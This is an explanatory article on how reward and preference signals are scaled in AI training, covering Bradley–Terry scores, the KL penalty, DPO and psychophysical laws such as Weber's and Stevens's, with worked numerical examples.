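# Linear, relative and logarithmic scaling of reward and preference signals in AI training

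## Which numbers are being scaled

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems with numerical feedback. The system receives a number that rates each result, and training makes results with higher numbers more likely. Developers use it, among other things, to make language models' answers more helpful, and there the numbers often come from a second model that imitates people's preferences. Training normally uses absolute differences between these numbers. Some researchers have proposed using ratios, ranks or logarithms instead, partly because human perception seems to work in proportions. A training run contains several kinds of number, and the effect of rescaling depends on which kind is rescaled.

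Suppose training raises one answer's score from 1 to 2 and another's from 10 to 11. On a linear scale the two gains are equal, since each score rose by 1. On a logarithmic scale the first gain is ln 2 − ln 1 ≈ 0.69 and the second is ln 11 − ln 10 ≈ 0.095, so the first is about seven times as large, and the second score would have to reach 20 to match it. Choosing between the scales requires some knowledge of what the scores represent.

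### Reward, return and value

Researchers call the learning system the agent and its rule for choosing actions the policy. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. It can only turn the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within 2 degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, but over many trials it learns a sensible policy, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off above.

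A reward concerns one moment. The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward the further off it lies:

Return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1 over four steps give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.73 = 2.63.

Value is the return that the agent expects from a given situation, such as a room at 67°F. Discussions of AI alignment also use the word for a moral principle, but only the numerical sense matters for scaling. Lambert complains in *The Nature of Preferences* that papers do not always distinguish the two.

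Many algorithms learn values by comparing successive estimates. Suppose the agent's value for a room at 67°F is 4. One step later the room is at 69°F, the agent has collected a reward of 1, and its value for the new situation is 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, a better estimate for the earlier situation is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The difference, 5.5 − 4 = 1.5, is the temporal-difference (TD) error. The algorithm moves the old value a fraction of the way toward the new estimate. If that fraction is a tenth, 4 becomes 4.15. The correction would also be 0.15 if the old value had been 40 and the new estimate 41.5.

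Language models fit this picture loosely. The situation is a user's prompt and the action is a whole answer. In the standard set-up, the model receives a single undiscounted reward for the complete answer, and the next prompt does not depend on that answer, so the return equals the reward. In longer conversations, an answer can affect later prompts and rewards, so return and reward can differ.

For mathematics or code, a program can often check a language model's answer and set the reward. Lambert describes how the developers of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, trained it largely on such checkable rewards and added models of human preference in the last stage. A right-or-wrong reward takes only two values, so any rescaling that keeps right above wrong is equivalent to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive one. (Taking logarithms would require starting values other than 0 and 1, because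 the logarithm of 0 is undefined.) The choice between linear and logarithmic scaling therefore hardly matters for a single reward of this kind, but it does matter for preference scores, which can take many values.

### Scores from comparisons

A reward model learns from human or AI judgements to give each answer a score. In an early example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI showed paid labellers pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then took a language model that could already write summaries, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained it on the labellers' choices. Their public dataset contains 64,832 comparisons.

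These choices contain no scores. To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how the two are related, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a positive worth, w, and sets the chance that answer A beats answer B at

P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

An answer with a worth of 3 beats an answer with a worth of 1 three times in four. Reward models use scores r in place of worths, with w = e^r, which means that a Bradley–Terry score is already a logarithm. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, shows, the formula then becomes

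P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a score gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. If the scores in the opening example are Bradley–Terry scores, the two improvements are equal, because the answer at 11 beats the one at 10 as often as the answer at 2 beats the one at 1.

A formula in probabilities suits the data, because people disagree about quality. On a subset of the summary comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another 73% of the time, and the labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which comes to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

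Loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them the same, and 2.13 if it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, and developers can set the zero where they like. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written reference summaries. Any summary below that average then has a negative score, which has no logarithm.

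Next, the language model trains against these scores. Training on the score alone can carry it into kinds of text that the reward model has never seen, where the scores are unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a charge, the KL penalty, for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the same language model before this stage. Training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy in training and π₀ the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the answers the policy produces, where π(y|x) and π₀(y|x) are the two models' probabilities for the answer. The number β sets the size of the penalty. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model has its reward reduced by 0.1 × log 10 = 0.23 points. Stiennon and colleagues add that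 the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one type of answer.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

best π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The divisor Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt does not change the solution, because the constant cancels out, as it does in the Bradley–Terry formula. Multiplying the rewards does change the solution, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

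Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimisation (DPO) from this. DPO trains the language model on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It uses β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) as an answer's score in the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Psychologists debated what can validly be done with such numbers long before anyone trained a reward model. In the 1930s, a British committee spent seven years on whether human sensation can be measured at all, without reaching agreement. Stevens (1946) responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in what changes to the numbers leave their meaning intact.

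An ordinal scale records only order, so its numbers can be changed in any way that preserves that order. The median still marks the same item after such a change, but strictly speaking, means and differences are not preserved. Stevens's example is mineral hardness. Opinion ratings are probably ordinal too, since the step from 5 to 6 on a 1-to-7 agreement scale may not be as large as the step from 6 to 7.

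An interval scale has equal steps and an arbitrary zero, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. One can multiply every reading by a positive constant and add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Differences, means and standard deviations are meaningful on an interval scale, but ratios are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example that 60°C is not twice as hot as 30°C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, and their ratio is about 1.6 instead of 2.

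A ratio scale, such as weight, has a true zero, and only its unit is arbitrary. A 20-kilogram sack is twice as heavy as a 10-kilogram sack, in pounds as well as in kilograms. Ratios are meaningful on this scale, as are all the operations allowed on the earlier ones. Stevens held that logarithms are proper only on ratio scales.

The opening example shows why. If we add 5 to every score, which an interval scale permits, the two improvements become 6 to 7 and 15 to 16. The linear gains are still 1 each, but the logarithmic gains become 0.15 and 0.065, so the first is now 2.4 times the second instead of seven times. If the scores were physical weights, that shift would not be allowed, and both the linear and logarithmic gains would be meaningful. The scale type therefore determines whether a logarithm is meaningful, but the decision to use one is a separate question.

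Bradley–Terry scores, like Celsius temperatures, have an arbitrary zero. Their unit is less arbitrary, because doubling every score widens a gap of 1 to 2 and raises the predicted win rate from 73% to 88%. Worths, which are the exponentials of these scores, have a true zero, so ratios between them are meaningful.

Stevens did not want the scheme applied too strictly, and he accepted that taking means of ordinal data often gives useful results. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson object to using the scheme as a guide for designing statistical software.

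### Where a ratio or a logarithm can enter

Taking the logarithm of each reward is different from taking the logarithm of the return. Suppose one course of action yields rewards of 1 and then 9, and another yields 5 and then 5, with no discounting. Both returns are 10, so their logarithms are equal. Adding the natural logarithms of the individual rewards instead gives 2.2 for the first course and 3.2 for the second, so the steadier course scores higher.

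A third approach changes how far the agent's estimates move after a TD error, leaving rewards and returns as they are. Takahashi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) built an algorithm whose learning follows the Weber–Fechner law, under which the perceived size of a change depends on the starting level. In their simulations and robot experiments, the algorithm learned faster at the start when rewards were small and continued to suppress punishments during learning.

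Reward-model training has a place of its own, the margin. Lambert's textbook gives the loss that Meta proposed for its Llama 2 models, which subtracts a margin m from the score gap:

Loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin m is larger when annotators rated the chosen answer further ahead of the rejected one. With m = 1, a score gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.31 without the margin, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. A designer could make m proportional to the difference in ratings or to its logarithm.

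Developers may also score one answer on several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and must then merge the scores into one reward.

| Quantity | Usual linear form | What changes with a ratio or logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | Rewards enter the sum as they are | Equal factors count as equal gains, and steady rewards beat one large reward with the same total |
| Return or value | The agent maximises the average return | Averaging the logarithms of returns can change which of two gambles ranks higher |
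| Learning update | The correction is a fixed fraction of the TD error | The same TD error causes a smaller correction where the value is already large |
| Preference score | The score itself serves as the reward | With ranks, or division by the group's spread, the reward depends on the other answers to the prompt |
| Margin | The margin grows in step with the difference in ratings | The margin still grows with the difference, but more and more slowly |
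| Combination of several rewards | A weighted sum, in which a high score offsets a low one | Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying, so one score near zero sinks the total |

Reward scaling interacts with the KL penalty, which itself uses the logarithm of a ratio. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model finds two answers equally likely, with rewards of 10 and 11. The best policy then makes the better answer e^1, or about 2.7, times as likely as the other. If the developer replaces the rewards with their logarithms, it is only 11/10 = 1.1 times as likely. For rewards of 1 and 2, the better answer is 2.7 times as likely with the original rewards and twice as likely with their logarithms. Taking logarithms therefore keeps most of the preference for the better answer when rewards are low and removes nearly all of it when they are high, unless the developer lowers β to compensate.

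## The argument from human perception

Part of the case for relative scaling comes from experiments on touch that the German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber published in 1834. Weber found that people's ability to tell two weights apart depends on the ratio between them. If someone can pick out the heavier of a 1-pound and a 1.2-pound weight nine times in ten, they would do equally well with a 10-pound and a 12-pound weight. An extra 0.2 pounds on top of 10 would be very hard to feel.

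### Weber's law and Fechner's logarithm

Psychologists call the smallest difference that a person can reliably detect the just-noticeable difference, or jnd. What counts as reliable is a convention. Experimenters often ask for 75% correct answers, while the example above used 90%. Weber's law is then

ΔS = kS

where S is the size of the stimulus, ΔS is the jnd and k is a constant, the Weber fraction, which is 0.2 in the example. Algom, in *The Weber–Fechner Law*, stresses that everything in this formula is physical. S and ΔS are both in pounds, and the person's only contribution is to report when two weights differ. The formula leaves open how heavy either of them feels.

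Gustav Fechner, a former student of Weber's, wanted a law of sensation itself, and he published one in 1860. The usual derivation adds an assumption to Weber's law: every jnd is an equally large step of sensation, wherever on the scale it falls. One can then measure how heavy something feels by counting jnds. Each step multiplies the weight by 1 + k, so n steps up from a starting weight S₀ lead to S = S₀(1 + k)ⁿ. Solving for n gives

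n = ln(S/S₀) / ln(1 + k)

Sensation therefore grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. With k = 0.2, going from 1 pound to 10 takes 12.6 steps, as does going from 10 to 100. An extra pound adds 3.8 steps to a 1-pound weight but about half a step to a 10-pound weight, the same sevenfold gap as in the opening example.

Weber's experiments cannot confirm that just-noticeable differences are equal steps of sensation. *Weber’s Law Doesn’t Imply Concave Representations or Concave Judgments* (2017) gives a short proof using two hypothetical people. The first person's inner signal for a weight is the true weight multiplied by a random error, so the signal is linear and its errors grow in proportion to the weight. The second person's inner signal is the logarithm of the weight plus a random error of constant size. Taking the logarithm of the first signal turns it into the second, so both people obey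 Weber's law exactly and make the same mistakes equally often, and no experiment on telling weights apart can distinguish them.

Algom calls "Weber–Fechner law" a misnomer because either Weber's law or Fechner's law could be true while the other is false. One can derive a logarithmic law of sensation without Weber's law, and Algom thinks Fechner arguably did so.

### Stevens's power law and the exceptions to Weber's law

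A century after Fechner, S. S. Stevens, who had by then published his classification of scales, simply asked people how strong a stimulus felt and had them answer with numbers. From the answers he concluded in 1957 that sensation follows a power law:

ψ = cIᵃ

Here ψ is the strength of the sensation, I is the intensity of the stimulus, c is a constant and a is an exponent that depends on the sense. Stevens gave exponents of about 0.33 for brightness and 3.5 for electric shock, and RIT's *Stevens' Power Law*, a university teaching page, gives 1 for the length of a line. A light ten times as intense therefore looks about twice as bright, a line twice as long looks twice as long, and a shock twice as strong feels about eleven times as strong.

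These exponents matter for reward scaling because copying the human scale would compress large values if judging answers resembled judging brightness, but stretch them if it resembled judging electric shocks.

Stevens's method has critics too. *On the difficulty to think in ratios* attributes a bias to it, and the likely cause, as its title suggests, is that people find it hard to think in ratios. The economists Argenziano and Gilboa (2017) make a sensible distinction in *Psychophysical foundations of the Cobb–Douglas utility function*. They take Stevens's law to be the better approximation of how strong a stimulus feels, and Weber's law to be probably the best first approximation of which stimuli people can tell apart.

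Weber's law is only approximate, even for telling stimuli apart. The Weber fraction often varies at low intensities. For loudness, the jnd grows roughly as S^0.8 or S^0.9, a little more slowly than the law predicts, which psychologists call the "near miss". This small deviation changes Fechner's logarithm into a power law. If the jnd grows as S^0.9 and all jnds are equal steps of sensation, the number of steps grows as S^0.1. *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* replaces Weber's law for hearing with a more general formula but keeps Fechner's idea of building a scale out of jnds.

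Discrimination between magnitudes varies more widely among animals. Worsley, Schroeder and Dixit (2025), in *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, collected 40 estimates from 29 species, from roundworms to mammals. They described the perceived difference between two stimuli as ΔI/I^k, where ΔI is the absolute difference, I is the average of the two magnitudes, and k is an exponent (not the Weber fraction). An exponent of 0 means that only the absolute difference matters, and an exponent of 1 is Weber's law. The average exponent was 0.96, but only 13 of the 40 estimates were close to 1. Eight were lower, ten were higher, and in three, animals discriminated better at larger magnitudes. The remaining six showed no clear effect of magnitude. In bumblebees and honeybees, discrimination between sugar solutions depends on the absolute difference in concentration.

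Weber's law also fails for written numbers, because people can easily tell apart whole numbers that differ by only 1, such as 3 and 4. Algom mocks a study that reported a Weber fraction of 8% for natural numbers, which would mean that the nearest larger number a person can distinguish from 200 is 216. The law does apply when people judge at a glance how many dots are on a page.

### Noticing a change and caring about it

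Bernoulli proposed a logarithmic law in 1738, more than a century before Fechner, but his was a law about money. The utility of a gain or loss ΔS to someone with wealth S is

u = q ln((S + ΔS)/S)

where q sets the unit. van Erp, Linger and van Gelder (2014), in *Fact Sheet Research on Bayesian Decision Theory*, set it by introspection. With $1,000 a month to spend, they reason, gaining or losing less than $10 would not move a person much, so they count $10 as one unit, which makes q about 100. For a student with $300 a month, gaining $200 is then worth 51 units and losing $200 costs 110. For someone with a million, gaining or losing $100,000 is worth about 10 units either way.

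The formula is the same as Fechner's, and van Erp and colleagues treat the two as one law, with money as the stimulus. But a person with $1,000 can easily perceive an extra $10 and still not care much about it. In *Bargaining via Weber's law*, Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024) therefore prefer to speak of tolerance to a change in money. Their example is a house buyer who may not dwell on a price difference as large as a month's salary.

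The sociologist Max Weber, who was not related to the Weber of the Weber–Fechner law, argued in a 1908 essay that diminishing utility and this psychophysical law are fundamentally distinct, and the economist George Stigler later agreed. Behavioural economists have nevertheless continued to cite the law to explain why people respond less and less to further gains and losses.

There is a more careful way of connecting the two. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, started from the observation that people cannot perfectly discriminate between levels of utility. Nobody can taste the difference between a cup of coffee with n grains of sugar and one with n + 1. Standard theory treats indifference as transitive, so a person who is indifferent at every single grain would have to be indifferent between no sugar and a bowlful. Luce's theory avoids this by making a person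 prefer x to y only if

u(x) − u(y) > δ

where δ is a jnd of utility. A chain of unnoticeable steps can then add up to a strong preference. The theory also gives preferences a strength, because one can count how many δ-steps separate two options.

Argenziano and Gilboa combine this with Weber's law. They assume that a consumer notices a change in the quantity of a good only when it exceeds a certain proportion, which is fixed for each good and doesn't depend on how much the consumer has of other goods. The consumer's utility is then a weighted sum of the logarithms of the quantities, at least for bundles that lie whole jnds apart. Economists call these Cobb–Douglas preferences. The goods with the smallest jnds get the largest weights.

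In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018), Argenziano and Gilboa use jnds to compare benefits between people, an idea that goes back to Edgeworth in 1881. A first dollar a day makes a very noticeable difference to someone who is starving, while someone who already spends $500 a day would hardly notice one more. There are probably more jnds between nothing and $100 than between $100 and $200, and Argenziano and Gilboa use this difference to give empirical meaning to the claim that money has diminishing value.

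Their result bases diminishing value on observable choices, but it does not show that value must depend on what people can notice. It relies on the axiom that society should treat a change to one person's bundle as an improvement exactly when that person can notice it and prefers it. Someone who thinks unnoticed losses still matter will reject this axiom.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument from perception to training has three premises:

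1. People sense magnitudes relatively, so that equal ratios feel like equal steps.
2. Judging the quality of an answer is like sensing a magnitude.
3. Training should copy the judge's scale.

If all three hold, a developer should compare rewards by their ratios or put them on a logarithmic scale.

The evidence for Weber's law covers only the smallest differences people can detect, but the premise that people sense magnitudes relatively is about differences anyone can see, such as the one between a poor answer and a good one. Algom calls the broader claim, that the ratio of two stimuli determines how different they seem, the Weber principle, and complains that researchers constantly test it and report the result as Weber's law. Dzhafarov and Colonius proved in 2011 that the law and the principle are independent. For large differences, the relevant evidence comes from Stevens, whose exponents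 vary too much from one sense to another to favour the logarithm in general.

An experimenter can check people's judgements of weight against a measurement in pounds, but the quality of an essay or a piece of advice has no such independent measure. Testing whether raters find two excellent answers harder to separate than two poor ones would require pairs that differ in quality by the same amount, and usually the only measure of that amount comes from the raters themselves. The evidence therefore has to come from related kinds of judgement.

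In the closest study, *Pleasant Emotional Feelings Follow One of the Most Basic Psychophysical Laws*, Berkovich and Meiran (2023) showed people emotional pictures and asked whether each one made them feel pleasant or unpleasant. According to Hedrih (2023), in *Intriguing new study reveals positive emotions follow a classical psychophysical law*, a news report on the study, the participants were 34 students, 29 of them women, who worked on their own computers at home. They pressed one of two keys to answer, and the researchers recorded each choice and how long it took.

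Ordinary rating scales have an arbitrary zero, so Weber's law would be meaningless on them. Berkovich and Meiran therefore inferred intensity from a model of decision-making, the linear ballistic accumulator, in which evidence for each possible response builds up until one of them reaches a threshold. They used the rate of build-up as the intensity of the feeling, with a rate of zero meaning no evidence at all. These intensities rose with the published norms for the pictures. As pleasant feelings became more intense, people registered them less precisely, as Weber's law predicts. Unpleasant feelings did not follow the law.

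A follow-up, *Both Pleasant and Unpleasant Emotional Feelings Follow Weber's Law* (2024), found that the wording of the question explains the difference. When the question mentioned positive feeling, alone or alongside negative feeling, pleasant feelings followed the law and unpleasant ones did not. When it asked only about negative feeling, the reverse was true.

These results make the premise more plausible because they extend Weber's law to a judgement with no physical stimulus strength behind it, but they don't establish it. Both samples were students, and the intensity scale depends on the accuracy of the model that produces it. Participants judged one picture at a time, whereas raters of AI answers usually compare two. An answer may also be right or wrong regardless of what the rater feels, whereas a feeling exists only in the person who has it. If the wording of the question determines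 which feelings follow the law, instructions to raters may likewise affect whether their judgements follow it, depending on whether they ask for the better answer or the one with fewer faults.

Fechner took Weber's law to be a law of perception, while Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of psychology, took it to be a law of judgement that arises when people compare sensations. *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* also traces the law to the process of choosing. If Wundt was right, there is more reason to expect the law wherever people compare things, including answers. But the law would then describe how people compare, so it would not be evidence that they represent quality on a logarithmic scale.

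Suppose a rater can tell an answer with two factual errors from an answer with one, but can't tell 21 errors from 20. A logarithmic scale of errors counts the step from two to one about 14 times as much as the step from 21 to 20. If every error misleads a reader equally, this weighting is wrong, and training on it would teach the model to neglect errors in long answers. Our sense of weight has a similar limit, described by Weber's law: the heavier an object is, the larger a change must be for us to notice it. Grocers therefore price potatoes by measured weight.

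Argenziano and Gilboa consider a society in which everyone gives one cent to a single person. No donor notices the loss, and the recipient becomes rich. They think such a scheme has "a feeling of deception", and they wrote their axiom so that it does not approve the scheme. A training signal that ignores any harm too small for a rater to notice would be open to the same objection, since such harms can add up.

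In their wine example, an expert notices many just-noticeable differences (jnds) between a great wine and an ordinary one, while a layperson notices few. If we allocate the wine by counting jnds, the expert gets the great one. This strikes most people as unfair, partly because the layperson could learn to tell the difference. Here, too, a person's sensitivity to a difference does not match its importance.

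Human beings do not always copy the perceptual limit themselves. In the experiments covered by *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions*, people who only mimed grasping an object followed Weber's law about as closely as people who judged its size by eye. Those who really grasped it adjusted their grip to differences too small for them to perceive. (Some researchers think that real grasping responds to the positions of an object's edges and not to its size.)

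Copying the judge's scale can make sense when the judge's feeling is what the developer wants to improve. If a story is meant to be enjoyed, an improvement that no reader can notice may not be worth training for, and a scale in units of noticeable enjoyment would be reasonable.

Noisy judgements also justify some caution. *Weber's Law Doesn't Imply Concave Representations or Concave Judgments* derives the best guess for someone whose errors grow in proportion to the true weight and who expects weights to be lognormally distributed, with very heavy ones rare. When something feels very heavy to this person, it is probably heavy, but error has probably made it feel heavier than it is, so the best guess is lower than the weight felt. On average, the guess is proportional to the true weight raised to a power below 1. If the variance of the weights is four times that of the errors on a logarithmic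 scale, the power is 0.8, and doubling the true weight multiplies the average guess by 1.74.

Noise in people's judgments is a good reason to shrink extreme ratings, but the reason weakens as the noise falls. If many raters judge each answer, their errors average out, the power approaches 1 and the compression disappears. The compression also depends on what the person expects. Someone who considers all weights equally likely beforehand makes guesses that, on average, rise linearly with the true weight, even if their inner signal is logarithmic. A developer who wants the rater's best estimate of quality therefore has no general reason to keep the logarithm.

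Van Erp and colleagues derive the logarithm without appealing to perception. They require that a perceived loss be the same in dollars as in cents, and that the losses from 100 to 10 and from 10 to 1 combine consistently into the loss from 100 to 1. Under some technical conditions, only the logarithm of the ratio satisfies both requirements. The proof depends on money having a ratio scale. For an interval scale, such as a reward model's scores, the corresponding requirement is that adding a constant to both numbers should not change the result, and the same reasoning then gives the plain difference.

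The premise about copying the judge is therefore the weakest of the three. What survives is a claim about value that needs no help from psychophysics: the fifth good example in an explanation may well add less than the first. A developer who believes this can build diminishing returns into the reward directly and defend them as a judgement about what helps users. (Copying Weber's law in the learning updates, as Takahashi and colleagues did, is a separate proposal.)

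### Weber's law in language models

Language models now serve as judges too. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether such models represent quantities as Weber's law would suggest. The tests mainly used two small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with Qwen-2.5-7B added later as a check.

Cacioli gave the models sentences containing numbers from 1 to 1,000, durations from a second to a year, or distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres, and measured how far apart the internal activations for different quantities were. On a linear scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 110 and 120, while on a logarithmic scale they are as far apart as 100 and 200. In the two main models, logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing in all 16 of the later layers and for all three kinds of quantity. In Llama's best layers for numbers, logarithmic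 spacing explained 83 to 88% of the variation in distance, against 14 to 32% for linear spacing. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better for numbers in Qwen.

Such spacing may come from the training text. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers in web documents and found that small numbers are far more common than large ones. Their frequencies roughly follow the pattern for which a logarithmic code is most efficient. The experiment did not vary the training text, so the link is only a correlation.

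The models' behaviour often did not match their internal spacing of numbers. One test asked which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", stands for the larger quantity. Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger quantity was 5% greater to 89% when it was three times as great. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the uncertainty is large, from 0.04 to 0.36. Qwen's estimate was similar and even less certain. Mistral's choices depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio, although its internal spacing was as logarithmic as Llama's. With plain digits, Llama was right 99.9% of the time at every ratio, much as Algom would expect for written numbers.

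Both main models did no better than guessing on durations and distances. This result may be weak evidence about magnitude itself, because the questions mixed units. The models represent "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" as different points, and Cacioli did not run the planned test with a single unit.

Cacioli also altered the activations directly, pushing them along the direction that encodes magnitude. In an early layer of Llama, this shifted the model's choices by about 3 percentage points, four times as much as pushing in random directions. In the late layer where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it made almost no difference. The strongest logarithmic pattern therefore did not drive the comparisons in this experiment, though the late layers may use magnitude in a way this method cannot detect.

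Cacioli's models compared quantities and did not grade answers, so the study does not measure how a model judge spaces its scores. It does indicate that finding logarithmic structure inside a judge would not establish that its verdicts follow ratios. This matters because training uses only the verdicts.

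## Why preference scores are already logarithms

Training turns the verdicts of raters and judges into scores, which are already logarithms under the standard Bradley–Terry model. Taking the logarithm of such a score gives the logarithm of a logarithm, and the result depends on the arbitrary choice of zero point.

### Scores, worths and odds

In the Bradley–Terry model, two answers' chances of winning are in proportion to their worths, so the odds are simply the ratio of the worths:

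odds of A over B = w(A)/w(B)

Since a score is the logarithm of a worth, taking the logarithm of both sides gives

ln(odds of A over B) = ln w(A) − ln w(B) = r(A) − r(B)

The gap between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their worths. If A scores 1.10 higher than B, A's worth is e^1.10, or about 3, times B's, so A wins about three times in four. If B also scores 1.10 higher than C, the odds of A beating C are about 9 to 1. Equal steps in score correspond to equal ratios in worth, which is what advocates of logarithmic scaling want.

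The formula includes a version of Weber's law, because the chance of telling two worths apart depends only on their ratio. But the law is an assumption here, since nobody can measure worth except through choices.

Strictly, the gap between two preference scores measures how consistently people choose one answer over the other, so odds of 3 to 1 don't mean that A is three times as good. If two essays are identical except for a typo in one, nearly every rater will pick the clean one, which makes the gap very large although the improvement is tiny. Graded judgements are needed to test whether the gap also tracks how much better people think an answer is.

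Several researchers arrived at this kind of model by different routes. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each option's appeal on an inner scale varies at random around a typical level, and that people choose whichever option appeals more at the moment. Bradley and Terry published their model for paired comparisons in 1952. In 1959, Luce started from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. If a diner picks soup over salad 3 to 1, adding pasta to the menu should not change those odds. Each option then has a worth, and its chance of being chosen is its worth divided by the total worth of all the options on the menu. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) derives one consequence, that a new option reduces every other option's chance by the same fraction.

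Thurstone usually assumed normally distributed noise, which gives a slightly different curve from Bradley and Terry's. The two agree exactly if the noise instead follows the type I extreme value distribution. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies this equivalence to softmax, the rule a language model uses to turn its internal numbers into probabilities for the next word. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise treats the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of a reward model with noisy scores. In all these versions the noise has the same spread everywhere on the scale, so a gap of 1 means the same at the top as at the bottom.

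### Taking the logarithm of a score

Suppose two answers have scores of 1 and 2. The better one wins 73% of the time. If we add 10 to every score, the two answers have scores of 11 and 12, and the better one still wins 73% of the time. The training loss is the same too, so no amount of comparison data can favour one pair of numbers over the other. Ratios and logarithms do change:

| Scores of the two answers | Chance that the better one wins | Ratio of scores | Logarithm of the ratio |
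|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 73% | 2 | 0.69 |
| 11 and 12 | 73% | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| 0 and 1 | 73% | undefined | undefined |
| −2 and −1 | 73% | 0.5 | −0.69 |

In the last row, the better answer even comes out as worse. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves more generally that when comparisons link all the answers and some set of scores fits them, that set is unique except for an added constant.

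Developers do shift scores in practice. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes subtracting the average reward, which makes training more stable without changing the preference probabilities. About half the scores may then be negative and so have no logarithm.

Worths have a true zero, so a developer could use them as rewards instead of scores, but this undoes the logarithm. The step from a score of 1 to 2 raises the worth from 2.7 to 7.4, while the step from 11 to 12 raises it by about 103,000. Adding a positive constant to every score would also multiply every reward, which has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty, so the developer would have to fix a unit first. Score gaps are easier to handle because the constant cancels out, so a developer can sensibly divide a gap by a reference size, as ratio-based margins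 do.

### What the KL penalty does to worths

Training a language model on these scores raises worths to a power. For one prompt, training maximises the average, over the policy's answers, of

r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π is the policy, π₀ the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. The reward r(y) can be written as β ln e^(r(y)/β), which lets us combine the two terms:

−β ln( π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)) )

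Dividing π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) by its total Z over all answers turns it into a probability distribution, π*. The whole objective is then β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy, which is the solution that Rafailov and colleagues started from. Because e^(r/β) is the same as (e^r)^(1/β), we get

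best π(y) = π₀(y) × w(y)^(1/β) / Z

Suppose people prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1 and the reference model is equally likely to give either answer. With β = 1, the trained model also gives A three times as often as B. With β = 0.5 the odds are 9 to 1, and with β = 0.1 they are 59,049 to 1.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% the other, and a model trained with β = 0.1 gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. The 99.9999% figure assumes that the gaps between the reward model's scores are log odds. If the gaps are too small, a β below 1 partly corrects them, so Xiao and colleagues suggest that r/β may estimate people's true scores better than r.

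### The dispute over preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues call it "preference collapse" when a trained model virtually ignores minority preferences, and they trace it to the KL penalty. Suppose people prefer apples to oranges 70 to 30, the reward model has learned this perfectly, and β = 1. If the reference model recommends the two fruits equally often, the trained model recommends apples 70% of the time. If the reference model recommends apples 90% of the time, the odds of apples become 9 × 7/3 = 21, and the trained model recommends them 95% of the time. If the reference model recommends oranges 90% of the time, the trained model recommends apples only 21% of the time, even though most people prefer them. The trained model can never give an answer that has zero probability under the reference model.

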